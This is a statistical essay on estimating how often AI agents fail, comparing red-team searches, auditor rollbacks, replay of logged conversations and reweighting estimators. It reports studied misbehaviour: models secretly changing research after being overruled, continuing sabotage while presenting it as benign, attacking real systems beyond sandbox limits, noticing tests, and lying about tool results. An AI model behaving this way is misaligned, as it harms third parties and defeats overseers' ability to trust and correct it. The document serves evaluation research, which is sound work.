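Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, applied a close relative of splitting to text generation. They start many responses to one prompt, all with equal weight. At each checkpoint they sort the unfinished responses into groups, then copy some and drop others so that every group has about the same number. The copies in a group share its total weight equally. The model continues each copy in its usual way, and the estimate is the combined weight of the finished responses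 that count as failures.

They prove that this is unbiased for any grouping that uses only information available at the checkpoint. The choice of groups still greatly affects how much the estimates vary.

In one test, a small model continued a children's story, and the rare event was a toxic continuation. Direct sampling of about a million stories gave an estimated probability of 1.24 in 100,000. Each weighted estimate used 14,336 samples, and the table shows averages over repeated estimates. The last column is the number of samples direct sampling needs divided by the number the method needs for the same precision, so a value below 1 means the method needs more samples.

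| How the responses were grouped | Average estimate, per 100,000 | Efficiency relative to direct sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Internal activations (last word and last layer), then toxicity score | 1.25 | 2.02 |
| Internal activations (average over all words), then toxicity score | 1.29 | 2.16 |
| Toxicity score only | 1.86 | 0.38 |
| At random | 2.14 | 0.18 |

Random grouping is as unbiased as the other methods, but 91% of its estimates were zero. Grouping by toxicity alone did worse than direct sampling, probably because the toxicity of a story's opening words is a poor predictor of whether the story will turn toxic. A monitor that reacts only to misbehaviour already under way could be a poor guide to which agent states to fork for the same reason.

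The close match between 1.25 and 1.24 is partly luck. A rate of 1.24 per 100,000 among about a million stories means direct sampling found only 13 toxic ones, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to 2.1 per 100,000. The efficiency gain is also modest, about a factor of two.

On a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, the method estimated how often harmful requests succeed, using 1,024 samples per estimate. For requests about disinformation, it estimated 2.23%, compared with 2.59% from 10,000 direct samples. For requests about illegal goods, it estimated 0.31%, compared with 0.25% from direct sampling. These events are common enough for direct sampling to work reasonably well.

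All the text comes from the unmodified model, so evaluators can reuse it if they change what counts as a failure. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which raised the direct estimate for another story prompt from 4.4 to 28.9 per 100,000. Rescoring the same weighted responses gave 28.5 with the better groupings. Two methods that steer the model towards the original event gave 11.3 and 12.1, because they had produced too few of the milder cases.

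## States picked by red-teamers and auditing models

A monitor with a fixed threshold will flag much the same states when rerun on the same logs. A red-teamer follows no fixed rule. They read some logs, get an idea, fork a state a few times, and then try again or move on, depending on what happened. Nobody records the selection probability π(s), and it would be hard to determine because it changes with the result of every fork.

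The search also adds errors. Suppose a red-teamer in the running example picks 100 states: 10 visibly risky, 10 quietly risky, and 80 ordinary ones that looked interesting. The average p(s) of these states is 3.04%, nearly nine times the overall failure rate of 0.349%. If the red-teamer forks each state ten times and counts a state as a failure when any fork fails, they should expect to report failures from about 16 of the 100 states, so the retries inflate the rate by another factor of five.

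### Retrying until something fails

If forks from a state are independent, each avoids failure with probability 1 − p, and all k of them avoid it with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one fails is therefore

failure on any of k branches = 1 − (1 − p)^k

| Kind of state | 1 fork | Any of 5 | Any of 10 | Any of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visibly risky | 20% | 67% | 89% | over 99.9% |
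| Quietly risky | 10% | 41% | 65% | 99.5% |
| Ordinary | 0.05% | 0.25% | 0.50% | 2.5% |
| All 100,000 states | 0.349% | 1.33% | 2.03% | 4.4% |

The bottom row involves no selection of states, yet the rate still rises almost sixfold with ten forks. Retries also hide differences between states. With 50 forks, the visibly and quietly risky states both fail almost every time, although one kind is twice as dangerous as the other.

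For a single state, an evaluator who knows k can calculate p(s) from the chance that at least one of k forks fails. If that chance is 65% for ten forks, p(s) is 10%. But this does not work for an average over different states. Applying it to the 2.03% in the bottom row gives 0.205%, which is 41% too low. The method also requires an accurate count of k, including attempts that the red-teamer abandoned and forgot about.

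Stopping at the first failure causes a different error. Suppose an evaluator forks a quietly risky state, whose true failure rate is 10%, until one fork fails, then divides one failure by the number of forks. The estimate will average 25.6%, because one time in ten the first fork fails and the estimate is 100%. The evaluator can avoid this error by fixing the number of forks in advance, or by continuing until the second failure and dividing 1 by the number of forks that came before it, which is right on average.

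Stopping early is much safer when the rule depends on the precision of the estimate rather than on finding something. *Optimal stopping*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes a tool that ends an evaluation once the estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. In tests on public benchmarks, it avoided between 57% and 97% of the planned runs without affecting the scores. The tool requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%, because a single rare success may be what the test is meant to find.

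Red-teamers also search over scenarios, and the one that fails most often in testing will tend to look worse than it is. If 100 scenarios each have a true failure rate of 10% and a red-teamer tries each one five times, there is a 58% chance that at least one will fail three times or more. Anyone who reported only that scenario would estimate its failure rate at 60% or higher.

Rerunning the selected scenario removes this error. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched simulated deployments for striking failures and began each case study with the clearest transcript. They then ran the scenario 20 more times on each model. In one scenario, an AI research agent objects to an experiment, but its team decides to run it anyway. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly changed the work in 11 of its 20 runs, Kimi K2.6 did so once, and ten other models never did. With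 only 20 runs per model, the 95% interval is about 34% to 74% for 11 out of 20 and 0% to 16% for none out of 20.

But fresh runs cannot correct for how the scenario was created. Lynch and colleagues had developed it mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and they warn that a low rate for another model might only mean that they had not found the version most likely to make that model fail. They also chose to present a transcript in which Gemini did not mention that it might be in an evaluation, although it did so in 12 of the 20 runs.

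### Rollbacks in automated audits

An auditing model can do this kind of search far faster than a person. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants inside an AI company. They used Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model (the auditor) tests another (the target). The auditor plays the user and makes up the outputs of the target's tools. It can also roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try something else, and it often does so when the target refuses or suspects a test.

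Each rollback starts a new branch, so one scenario can produce conflicting results. If the target mentions on the first branch that it is being tested but doesn't on the second, it is unclear whether the scenario should count as showing test awareness. Souly and colleagues therefore distinguished three measures: whether something happened on the last branch, whether it happened on any branch, and the share of a scenario's branches on which it happened.

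How these measures go wrong depends on what triggers the rollback. The table shows two hypothetical auditors that allow at most three branches. The first rolls back whenever the target mentions a test, which happens on 30% of branches. The second rolls back whenever the target behaves well, and the target fails on 10% of branches.

| Auditor rolls back when the target | True rate per branch | Last branch | Any branch | Average over branches |
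|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a test | 30% | 2.7% | 30% | 17% |
| Behaves well | 10% | 27% | 27% | 17% |

Using only the last branch makes test awareness look eleven times rarer than it is and failure almost three times more common. Averaging over branches also gives the wrong rates in both rows, because the number of branches depends on what happened on them. Using only the first branch would give the right rates, because the auditor has not yet reacted to anything at that point.

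In real audits, the rate differs from branch to branch because the auditor changes its approach after a rollback. The case study still found less test awareness on the last branch, as expected. Souly and colleagues used last-branch results to compare their set-up with the original version of Petri. These results suit their question, which was whether the auditor could find a branch without any test awareness. They add that the auditor may only be finding a branch where it fails to notice the awareness, though they expect this effect to be minor for current models.

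The plotted rate at which models mention a test is an average over branches. Across all the scenarios, a preview version of Opus 4.5 mentioned a possible test in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with reasoning. Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% and 36.3% of cases, respectively.

The number of branches also depends on how the audit is set up. When the target worked without a user, the auditor could roll back only after sending at least five notices asking it to continue. Some targets that had refused began to comply after two or three notices. In the interactive version, the same refusal might have ended the branch.

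For sabotage, a scenario counted as flagged if a language-model judge flagged at least one of its branches. The judge flagged a small share of scenarios, and every flagged case in the subset that people reviewed was a false positive. In most of them, the target had a reasonable justification for acting in a less than ideal way. Counting a scenario when any branch is flagged raises the false-positive rate. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of branches and its errors are independent, it will flag 4.9% of scenarios that have five branches each, even if no model sabotages anything.

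The auditor's instructions also matter. Souly and colleagues told the auditor that its ultimate goal was to find misalignment, and it sometimes made harmless tasks more provocative. For example, it turned a task about improving a model's mathematics into one about teaching models to solve homework problems instead of giving pedagogical advice, which some targets refused. Removing this pressure reduced refusals by Sonnet 4.5 but slightly increased them for Opus 4.5 Preview, so an aggressive auditor doesn't always raise the measured rate.

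### Continuing sabotage that another model began

UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, published in April 2026, describes a test that starts from states in which something has already gone wrong. A separate model generated realistic records of an agent sabotaging safety research. The testers cut these records at various points, gave them to the tested model as its own history, and checked whether it corrected the problem or actively continued the sabotage. They also ran an unprompted test, in which models began the research tasks with a clean history.

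| Model | Unprompted sabotage | Actively continued sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | none found | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | none found | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | none found | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | none found | 0% |

The first column estimates how often a model starts to sabotage research on its own in scenarios like these. If a model ran each of the suite's 297 scenarios once and sabotaged none, that result would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%. The first column is closer than the second to an overall failure rate, but it reflects the institute's mix of scenarios, not the mix of tasks in actual use.

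The second column estimates the average p(s) over states that another model wrote and the testers selected. To get a failure rate for actual use, one would have to multiply this average by how often a model ends up in such a state, which nobody knows. If that happened in one run in 10,000, the 7% for Mythos Preview would add seven sabotaged runs per million. The unprompted results suggest that these models seldom reach such states by themselves, but a model could also inherit a half-finished job from another model, as in UK AISI's example.

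Continuing sabotage might also be a sign that a model would start it in a situation the unprompted test did not cover. UK AISI considers this possible but unclear. I would not be surprised either way, and the results from these four models can't settle it, because all four have the same value in the first column, so we can't see whether it varies with the second.

Models that continued the sabotage differed in how openly they did so. When the inserted history contained reasoning about sabotage, Mythos Preview reasoned about sabotage while presenting its work as benign in 65% of its continuations, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. These are shares of the few percent of cases in which a model continued the sabotage. In the accompanying paper, Kirk, Souly and colleagues report that the models seldom recognised that the earlier steps were not their own.

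### Forks from real incidents

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) took its fork points from serious incidents in which several Anthropic models attacked real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The attacks were possible because a misconfigured environment gave the models internet access that they had been told they did not have. Researchers cut the transcripts at chosen actions and let a model continue for one or more turns, with another Claude model simulating the tool outputs in the longer continuations. A language-model grader then judged whether the model still took the harmful step.

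Three of the fork points came just before a model did something harmful. At the fourth, action 1,238, an internal research model had recognised a real company and called off its attack. The table shows how often each model held back. Most values are approximate readings from charts.

| Fork point | Model in the original run | Original model | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 67, next turn | Mythos 5 | 23% | 100% | 85% |
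| Action 764, next turn | Internal research model | near 0% | near 0% | 75% |
| Action 1,816, next turn | Opus 4.7 | 17% | 48% | 82% |
| Action 1,238, within ten turns | Internal research model | 5.5% | 0% | 14% |

These rates describe four moments in runs of roughly 1,300 to 2,100 actions. They also depend on what the grader counts. From action 67, Mythos 5 went ahead on the next turn in about 77% of continuations, but in a separate five-turn test from the same point, it acted outside its sandbox in about 45%. Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than absolute rates, because a grader's errors affect both sides of a comparison.

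The newer models mostly look safer in the first three rows, but the choice of fork points favours them. Each point is in the table because the original model went on to do harm there. In the running example, suppose a second agent fails in 10% of visibly risky states and 20% of quietly risky ones, the reverse of the first agent. Both agents have an overall failure rate of 0.349%, but in forks from the 349 states where the first agent failed, the first fails 14.3% of the time and the second 11.5%. The second agent looks a fifth safer only because the evaluator chose states where the first had failed.

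Anthropic also advises caution because the newer models were continuing actions they had not taken themselves and, in the first three rows, had only one turn. It therefore also ran full simulations with an auditing model. In a scenario modelled on the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. This is better evidence of an improvement, although the auditor was trying to provoke failures and Anthropic does not know how often such conditions arise in use.

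The ranking also changes with the scenario. Sonnet 4.6 took severely harmful actions in 27% of those runs, far less often than Mythos 5. But when the task was impossible without crossing a sandbox boundary, Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross it in 70% of runs and Mythos 5 in 59%.

In the last row, the internal model repeated its decision to stop in only 5.5% of replays. Its earlier conclusion in the same run, that the internet it could reach was a simulation, was typical and recurred in 75% of replays.

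If the formula for k branches applies, with every ten actions bringing an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have about an even chance of stopping within 120 actions. If its decisions are strongly correlated, it might continue indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

### Finding failures and testing their causes

Despite these problems, a good red-teamer finds failures that a random sample would almost certainly miss. Souly and colleagues consider it a key next step to develop better methods of searching for failures while keeping the scenarios realistic.

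Chosen states are also good for testing what causes a behaviour, because an evaluator can compare forks from the same state with and without a change. Anthropic did this with the Opus 4.7 incident. The model acted against the real company in 69% of unedited continuations and in 67% when the researchers added evidence that the company was real. Adding a notice that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and a firmer note from the operator reduced it to zero. The model's behaviour therefore depended far more on whether it seemed to have permission than on whether the target was real.

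Mythos 5 responded differently. With evidence of a real target at action 67, the share of continuations in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside its sandbox about as often as before. An explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from taking its original route, although in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated alternative.

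The effect of a change can vary a lot between nearby states. A reminder of the task's limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of continuations when it came immediately before the fork, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. An evaluator who tested reminders only immediately before the fork would greatly overestimate how well they work.

Random sampling would have been a poor way to study any of this, because so few runs contain such a decision. The same is true of a July 2026 incident at UK AISI. The institute's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge. In 10 of them, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the 10 runs and 17 of the 19 actions, most of which came from one sustained effort by a single agent. Some agents also found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind, so the runs were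 not independent and a standard confidence interval would be too narrow. The institute could not say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

To investigate why Mythos 5 behaved as it did in the original test, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) built simulated versions of that test in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other providers showed similar problems, though less prominently.

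Once a search has revealed a cause, the logs can sometimes show how common it is. If a red-teamer in the running example discovers that the agent misuses credentials after silently loading a colleague's file, the company can search all 100,000 runs for that event and will find all the quietly risky states, including those the monitor missed. But to estimate how often these states lead to failure, it has to fork a random sample of them, because the one the red-teamer found may well be among the worst.

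## Replaying a random sample of conversations compared with replaying known bad ones

Developers often keep the conversations in which a model misbehaved and rerun them on each new model. OpenAI calls its collection Challenging Prompts. Rerunning these conversations applies a known-failure rule across models, because an old model's failures determine which states the new model continues from. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tested how well scores on these prompts predict misbehaviour after release, compared with forecasts from a random sample of conversations.

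### From old conversations to a forecast

Their method, *deployment simulation*, has five steps:

1. Pick user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to and including that message.
2. Let the new model write the next response.
3. Run an automated audit of the responses to look for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Fix a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour and measure how often it occurs. This rate is the forecast.
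5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Each shortened conversation is a logged state, and each new response is a very short fork. Every message is equally likely to be selected, so the failure rate per response has no selection bias. This rate is not the same as the share of conversations that contain a failure.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, of which 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It left out business customers, coding agents, conversations with attachments and users who had not agreed to this use of their data, so the sample is random only within the remaining traffic. A language model graded each response for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were types of harmful content, such as harassment, and nine concerned the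 model's own conduct, such as lying about what a tool had returned.

Williams and colleagues registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

### Which method predicted better

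Challenging Prompts cover nine of the harmful-content categories, so three releases give 27 cases in which to predict whether a rate would rise or fall. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed at least 1.5-fold, random replay got the direction right 12 times and Challenging Prompts 7 times.

Half of the six misses for Challenging Prompts involved extremism. No model gave an unsafe response to those prompts, so the scores could not be used to predict any change. Without extremism, random replay was right in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7. Over all 27 cases, including those where the rate barely changed, random replay was right in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16. Random replay looks better, but the margin is uncertain with so few cases.

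The table shows the results for GPT-5.4. The last three columns are rates per 100,000 responses.

| Category | Unsafe responses to Challenging Prompts | Forecast from Challenging Prompts | Forecast from random replay | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 53.9 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 47.6 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 18.6 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.9% | 23.7 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
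| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 12.1 | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 3.4% | 6.6 | 7.9 | 12.3 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 0.7 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 0.1 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 4.5 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

The raw scores on Challenging Prompts are far higher than the actual rates, by factors ranging from about 60 for sexual content to over 1,200 for graphic violence. The prompts make GPT-5.4 look worse on graphic violence than on sexual content, but in real use it produced disallowed sexual content eight times as often as disallowed graphic violence.

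Random replay gave the better forecast in six of the nine categories. For the formal test, Williams and colleagues scored each forecast rate q against the observed rate k:

score = −[k log q + (1 − k) log(1 − q)]

A lower score is better. They then calculated how often random replay would do at least this well on average if a coin toss decided which method got the better score in each category. With nine categories, this happens in 24 of the 512 possible combinations of tosses, so p = 0.047.

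Williams and colleagues do not treat this result as confirmatory, because they corrected an error in the forecasts from Challenging Prompts after seeing the outcomes. The correction improved those forecasts, and the p-value before the correction was 0.006, so there is no sign that they adjusted the analysis to favour their own method.

Random replay did not predict GPT-5.4's misbehavior rates better than simply assuming they would match GPT-5.2's. It did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). Many rates barely changed between the two models, and assuming no change is hard to improve on in those cases.

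Random replay was more accurate than assuming no change in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed at least 1.5-fold. But nobody knows before release which rates will change, and picking categories this way excludes the cases where assuming no change works well. A fairer test uses the categories where replay predicted a large change. Its forecast differed more than twofold from GPT-5.2's actual rate in five categories. Replay was closer to the truth than assuming no change in two of these and further away in three. Its best result was for lying about tools, where the rate rose from 65 to 207 per 100,000 and replay had predicted 198.

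### Why the calibration failed

To turn scores on Challenging Prompts into forecasts, Williams and colleagues fitted a line for each category:

log(actual rate) = α × log(score on Challenging Prompts) + β

They used the three earlier models to estimate α and β, then put GPT-5.4's score into the equation. Estimating two unknowns from three points leaves little data to check how well the line fits.

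For sexual content, the published figures give an α of about −1, meaning that the earlier models that did worse on the prompts produced less sexual content in real use. GPT-5.4 had the worst score of the four models, so the line forecast a low rate, 53.9 per 100,000. The actual rate was 110.2, the highest of the four. The slope for violent wrongdoing is also negative, at about −0.6.

For non-violent wrongdoing, α is about 0.8, which at least has the expected sign. But GPT-5.2 had given unsafe responses to 7.7% of these prompts, and GPT-5.4 gave none. Because the logarithm of zero is infinite, Williams and colleagues added half a failure to each count. The line then predicted a fall from 13.2 to 0.7 per 100,000, but the actual rate only fell to 11.4. GPT-5.4 had stopped failing on the collected prompts but still failed almost as often elsewhere.

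A calibration like this works only if the chosen states and all the others become safer or riskier together. Suppose that three earlier versions of the coding agent in the running example differed only by a common factor applied to every p(s). The failure rate in forks from the 1,890 flagged states would always be 27.5 times the overall failure rate, so the company could reasonably divide the rate in those forks by 27.5 to estimate the overall rate.

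Suppose a new version fails in 1% of visibly risky states and 20% of quietly risky ones, with no change in ordinary states. Forks from the same flagged states fail 0.61% of the time, which gives a forecast of 0.022%. The true rate is 0.259%, nearly twelve times the forecast. Forking 1,890 randomly chosen states would produce only about five failures, so the estimate would be imprecise but correct on average.

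The prompts and graders can also change. In the figures that Williams and colleagues used, GPT-5.1 gave unsafe responses to 16.3% of the prompts about non-violent wrongdoing. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the figure for the same model was 1.0% in what appears to be the same category. A line fitted to the old scores would not work with the new ones.

### Replay errors and changes in use

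A forecast from random replay can be wrong because the replay differs from real use, or because people use the new model differently from the old one. Williams and colleagues separated these errors by also letting GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations:

forecast ÷ actual rate = (rate replaying GPT-5.2's conversations ÷ rate replaying GPT-5.4's) × (rate replaying GPT-5.4's conversations ÷ actual rate)

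The first ratio measures the effect of changes in use, and the second measures the error from the replay. These two effects can partly cancel. With a perfect replay, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold, so the biggest errors came mainly from the replay.

The largest error was for *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Changes in use can explain at most a factor of 2.5, so replaying the conversations must itself have lowered the rate at least eightfold. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the replay ran the model on different software from production, a problem they have since fixed.

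Later replays were more accurate. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reports that when GPT-5.5 replayed its own conversations, the median error was 1.2-fold for harmful content and 1.5-fold for misaligned behaviour. To predict changes, OpenAI now compares simulations of the new and old models, so that errors common to both cancel. But it had changed the method so much that it could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5.

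Calculator hacking also shows an advantage of random replay. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, so nobody could have collected prompts that had caused it in earlier models. Williams and colleagues found that their audit of a simulated GPT-5.1 deployment would have revealed it before release. But the behaviour was fairly common, so this one success is weak evidence of how well the audit would find rarer ones.

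Even a random sample can be out of date. For a typical category, misbehaviour rates varied more while one model was in use than from one model to the next. Sampling only the most recent conversations would probably help, although some of the variation came from changes OpenAI made to the models' instructions.

### Old public conversations

Outside researchers usually cannot see a company's logs. Williams and colleagues therefore also replayed 100,000 random conversations from WildChat, a public dataset from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to share their conversations in return for free access to ChatGPT. The average error was 2.44-fold with WildChat, compared with 1.75-fold with recent private conversations. Replaying WildChat conversations also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, only slightly better than chance.

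Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that errors were about 37 times larger in six categories of agent-related behaviour, including lying about tools, than in the other categories. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations they used had at most two user messages. Random sampling can't make up for a dataset that contains few of the situations in which agents fail.

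### Coding agents

The main study regenerates one response per conversation. Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns, but this was a preliminary test on chat, and agents may well differ. In the running example, an agent could load a colleague's credential in one turn and misuse it several turns later. A one-turn fork from the earlier state would miss the misuse.

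Replaying an agent is also harder because its tools read and change files, websites and other systems. Letting an unreleased model use the real systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. A separate experiment used about 120,000 runs of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, by the company's own staff, with another language model making up the tool outputs. A judge compared the real and simulated endings of each run and picked the simulated one as real only 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no extra help.

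The simulator then received the original run, a copy of the code from that moment, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only access to network services. After this change, the judge picked the simulated ending 49.5% of the time, almost exactly as often as it would by guessing.

Regenerated endings can look real to a judge and still contain failures at the wrong rate. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a more direct check of this rate, in which GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding traffic. The rates of misaligned behaviour roughly matched those in the real runs, within the margin of error. These tests regenerated only the last turn of each run, although a turn can include many tool calls.

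OpenAI later used the method on 54,218 internal coding tasks for its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 replays with GPT-6 Astra and 73 with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of replays. The rate was 0.76% in the original runs, which came from several models. This awareness could have made Astra behave better in the replays than it would in real use. But Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol on tasks where neither model showed such awareness.

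### Failures too rare for a random sample

OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million. For such rare failures, OpenAI still relies on red-teaming and tests built to provoke them.

Williams and colleagues propose replaying more of the conversations in which misbehaviour is likely, then weighting each result to offset its higher probability of selection. This requires knowing those probabilities, which is easy if researchers set them in advance but difficult for a collection of prompts that grew out of past failures. The correction would also miss failures that depend on a new ability or tool if no old conversation gives the model a reason to use it.

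## Reweighting chosen states by their chance of being chosen

If a chooser had a 1% chance of picking a state, that state stands for about 100 states like it. An evaluator who knows this chance can undo the effect of the selection by giving the state a weight of 100. Survey statisticians have used such weights since at least 1952, when Horvitz and Thompson published the estimator now named after them in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*.

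### The Horvitz–Thompson and Hájek estimators

Let p̂(s) be the share of forks from state s that fail. The *Horvitz–Thompson estimator* divides this by the selection probability, adds up the results for the chosen states, and divides by the number of runs:

Horvitz–Thompson estimate = (Σ p̂(s) ÷ π(s)) ÷ N

The proof that this is right on average takes two lines. Let I(s) be 1 if the chooser picks s and 0 if not. Then

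E[I(s) p̂(s) ÷ π(s)] = π(s) p(s) ÷ π(s) = p(s)

and adding this up over all N states and dividing by N gives the overall failure rate.

The proof works for good and bad monitors alike, and the choices need not be independent of one another. But it has three conditions:

- The evaluator knows π(s) for every chosen state.
- π(s) is above zero for every state from which the agent could fail.
- Someone records π(s) when the choice is made, because a later change to the monitor's prompt or threshold can make the old probabilities impossible to recover.

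In the running example, suppose that the monitor really does flag each state at random with the listed probability, and the evaluators fork each flagged state once. On average, the weights recover all 349 failures:

| Kind of state | States flagged | Weight of each | Failures in the forks | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visibly risky | 900 | 1.11 | 180 | 200 |
| Quietly risky | 10 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
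| Ordinary | 980 | 100 | 0.49 | 49 |
| All | 1,890 | | 181.5 | 349 |

The *Hájek estimator* divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of runs:

Hájek estimate = (Σ p̂(s) ÷ π(s)) ÷ (Σ 1 ÷ π(s))

The Hájek estimator is an ordinary weighted average, so it always falls between 0% and 100%. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator can exceed 100% because the weights in a given sample rarely add up to exactly 100,000. If the evaluators used it to estimate the share of runs that do *not* fail, which is 99.65%, the estimate would exceed 100% almost half the time. The Hájek estimator also works when the evaluators know only relative probabilities, such as that one state was twice as likely to be picked as another.

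The Hájek estimator has a small bias, which *Worth Weighting?* (2017) puts on the order of one over the expected sample size, but its variance is usually lower. *Adaptive normalization for IPW estimation* (2021) attributes part of the lower variance to errors in the numerator and denominator that tend to move together. For the failure rate in the example, the choice hardly matters because both estimators have a standard error of about 0.123 percentage points.

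### Effective sample size

Unequal weights usually make an estimate less precise. The standard measure of this is the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted observations that would give the same precision:

effective sample size = (Σ w)² ÷ Σ w²

where w is the weight 1 ÷ π(s). For the 1,890 flagged states, this comes to about 1,010. Nearly all the weight belongs to the 990 quietly risky and ordinary states, and the 900 visibly risky ones add little.

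In extreme cases, reweighting leaves a very small effective sample. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, estimates the chance that a software project expected to take about 18 days will take more than 70. In a first attempt, Owen made all ten tasks in the simulation run four times longer and then reweighted the results. The effective sample size was 4.9 out of 10,000, and a single simulated project held 43% of the weight.

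However, the formula assumes that outcomes are unrelated to the weights, which is rarely true when someone has chosen states for their risk. In Owen's final version, which stretched only the four tasks that determine the finishing date, the effective sample size was 7,470 out of 200,000, yet the variance was about 1,200 times lower than with plain sampling. In the running example, the formula gives an effective sample size of 1,010, but an evaluator would need about 2,300 randomly chosen states, with one fork each, to match the weighted estimate's precision. The formula underestimates this number because more than half the failures come from visibly risky states, whose weights are small.

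A more serious problem is that 100 of the 349 weighted failures depend on about ten quietly risky states. With one fork per state, there is a 37% chance that none of these forks fails, and a 23% chance that no fork from any state with a weight of 100 fails, including the ordinary ones. In the second case, the estimate would be about 0.2%, with a standard confidence interval of roughly 0.17% to 0.23%, and nobody could tell from the data that the true rate is 0.349%.

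Running more forks per state reduces the standard error, but even unlimited forks would leave it at 0.032 percentage points. Almost all of this remaining error comes from chance variation in how many quietly risky states the monitor flags, which will usually be between 4 and 16.

Large weights also magnify grading errors. If a judge wrongly counts one harmless fork in a thousand as a failure, the estimate in the example rises by about 0.1 percentage points, because on average one of the forks with a weight of 100 will be a false alarm. Every failure with a large weight is therefore worth checking by hand.

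### Capping the weights

Statisticians often cap large weights, which they call clipping or truncation. *Three Routes to One Answer* (2026), a guide for applied researchers, treats any probability below 0.025 as 0.025, so no weight can exceed 40. In its own data, the rule changed none of the 1,566 observations.

In the running example, the same rule would change 990 of the 1,890 weights. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the failure rate would fall by about a quarter, to 0.260% on average, because each quietly risky state would stand for 40 states instead of 100. The Hájek estimate would almost double, to 0.639%, because the cap also reduces the weight of the many ordinary states that do not fail.

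Capping can still help when data are scarce. With one fork per state, the cap reduces the typical error of the Horvitz–Thompson estimate from 0.123 to 0.103 percentage points, because the gain in stability outweighs the bias. But with ten times as many logs, the typical error would be 0.091 points with the cap and 0.039 without it. The bias doesn't shrink as the company collects more data, so the cap should be looser for larger samples.

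Capping the weights may also fail to help. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) tested caps of 5, 10 and 50 on benchmarks where no weight exceeded 50, and the median change in error was zero for every cap. Large weights tended to accompany large errors, but both resulted from a selection rule that gave some cases very little chance of being chosen.

### Randomised selection with a floor

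Most monitors score each state and flag those above a fixed threshold, so π(s) is 1 for flagged states and 0 for all others. Every weight is then 1, and reweighting has no effect. In the running example, the Horvitz–Thompson estimate would be 0.181% and the Hájek estimate 9.60%, the same two wrong answers the evaluators would get without weights.

The figures 0.90 and 0.01 would then describe only the share of each kind of state that the monitor flags. They would work as selection probabilities only if flagged and unflagged states of the same kind fail equally often.

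To fix this, the evaluators can add their own randomness. For example, they could fork every flagged state and have a computer pick each unflagged state with a probability of 1%. This adds about 981 states, each with a weight of 100. On average, the flagged states contribute 181.5 failures and the unflagged ones contribute 1.675 × 100 = 167.5, for a total of 349 again. The 1% is a *floor*, the minimum chance every state has of being picked, however harmless it looks.

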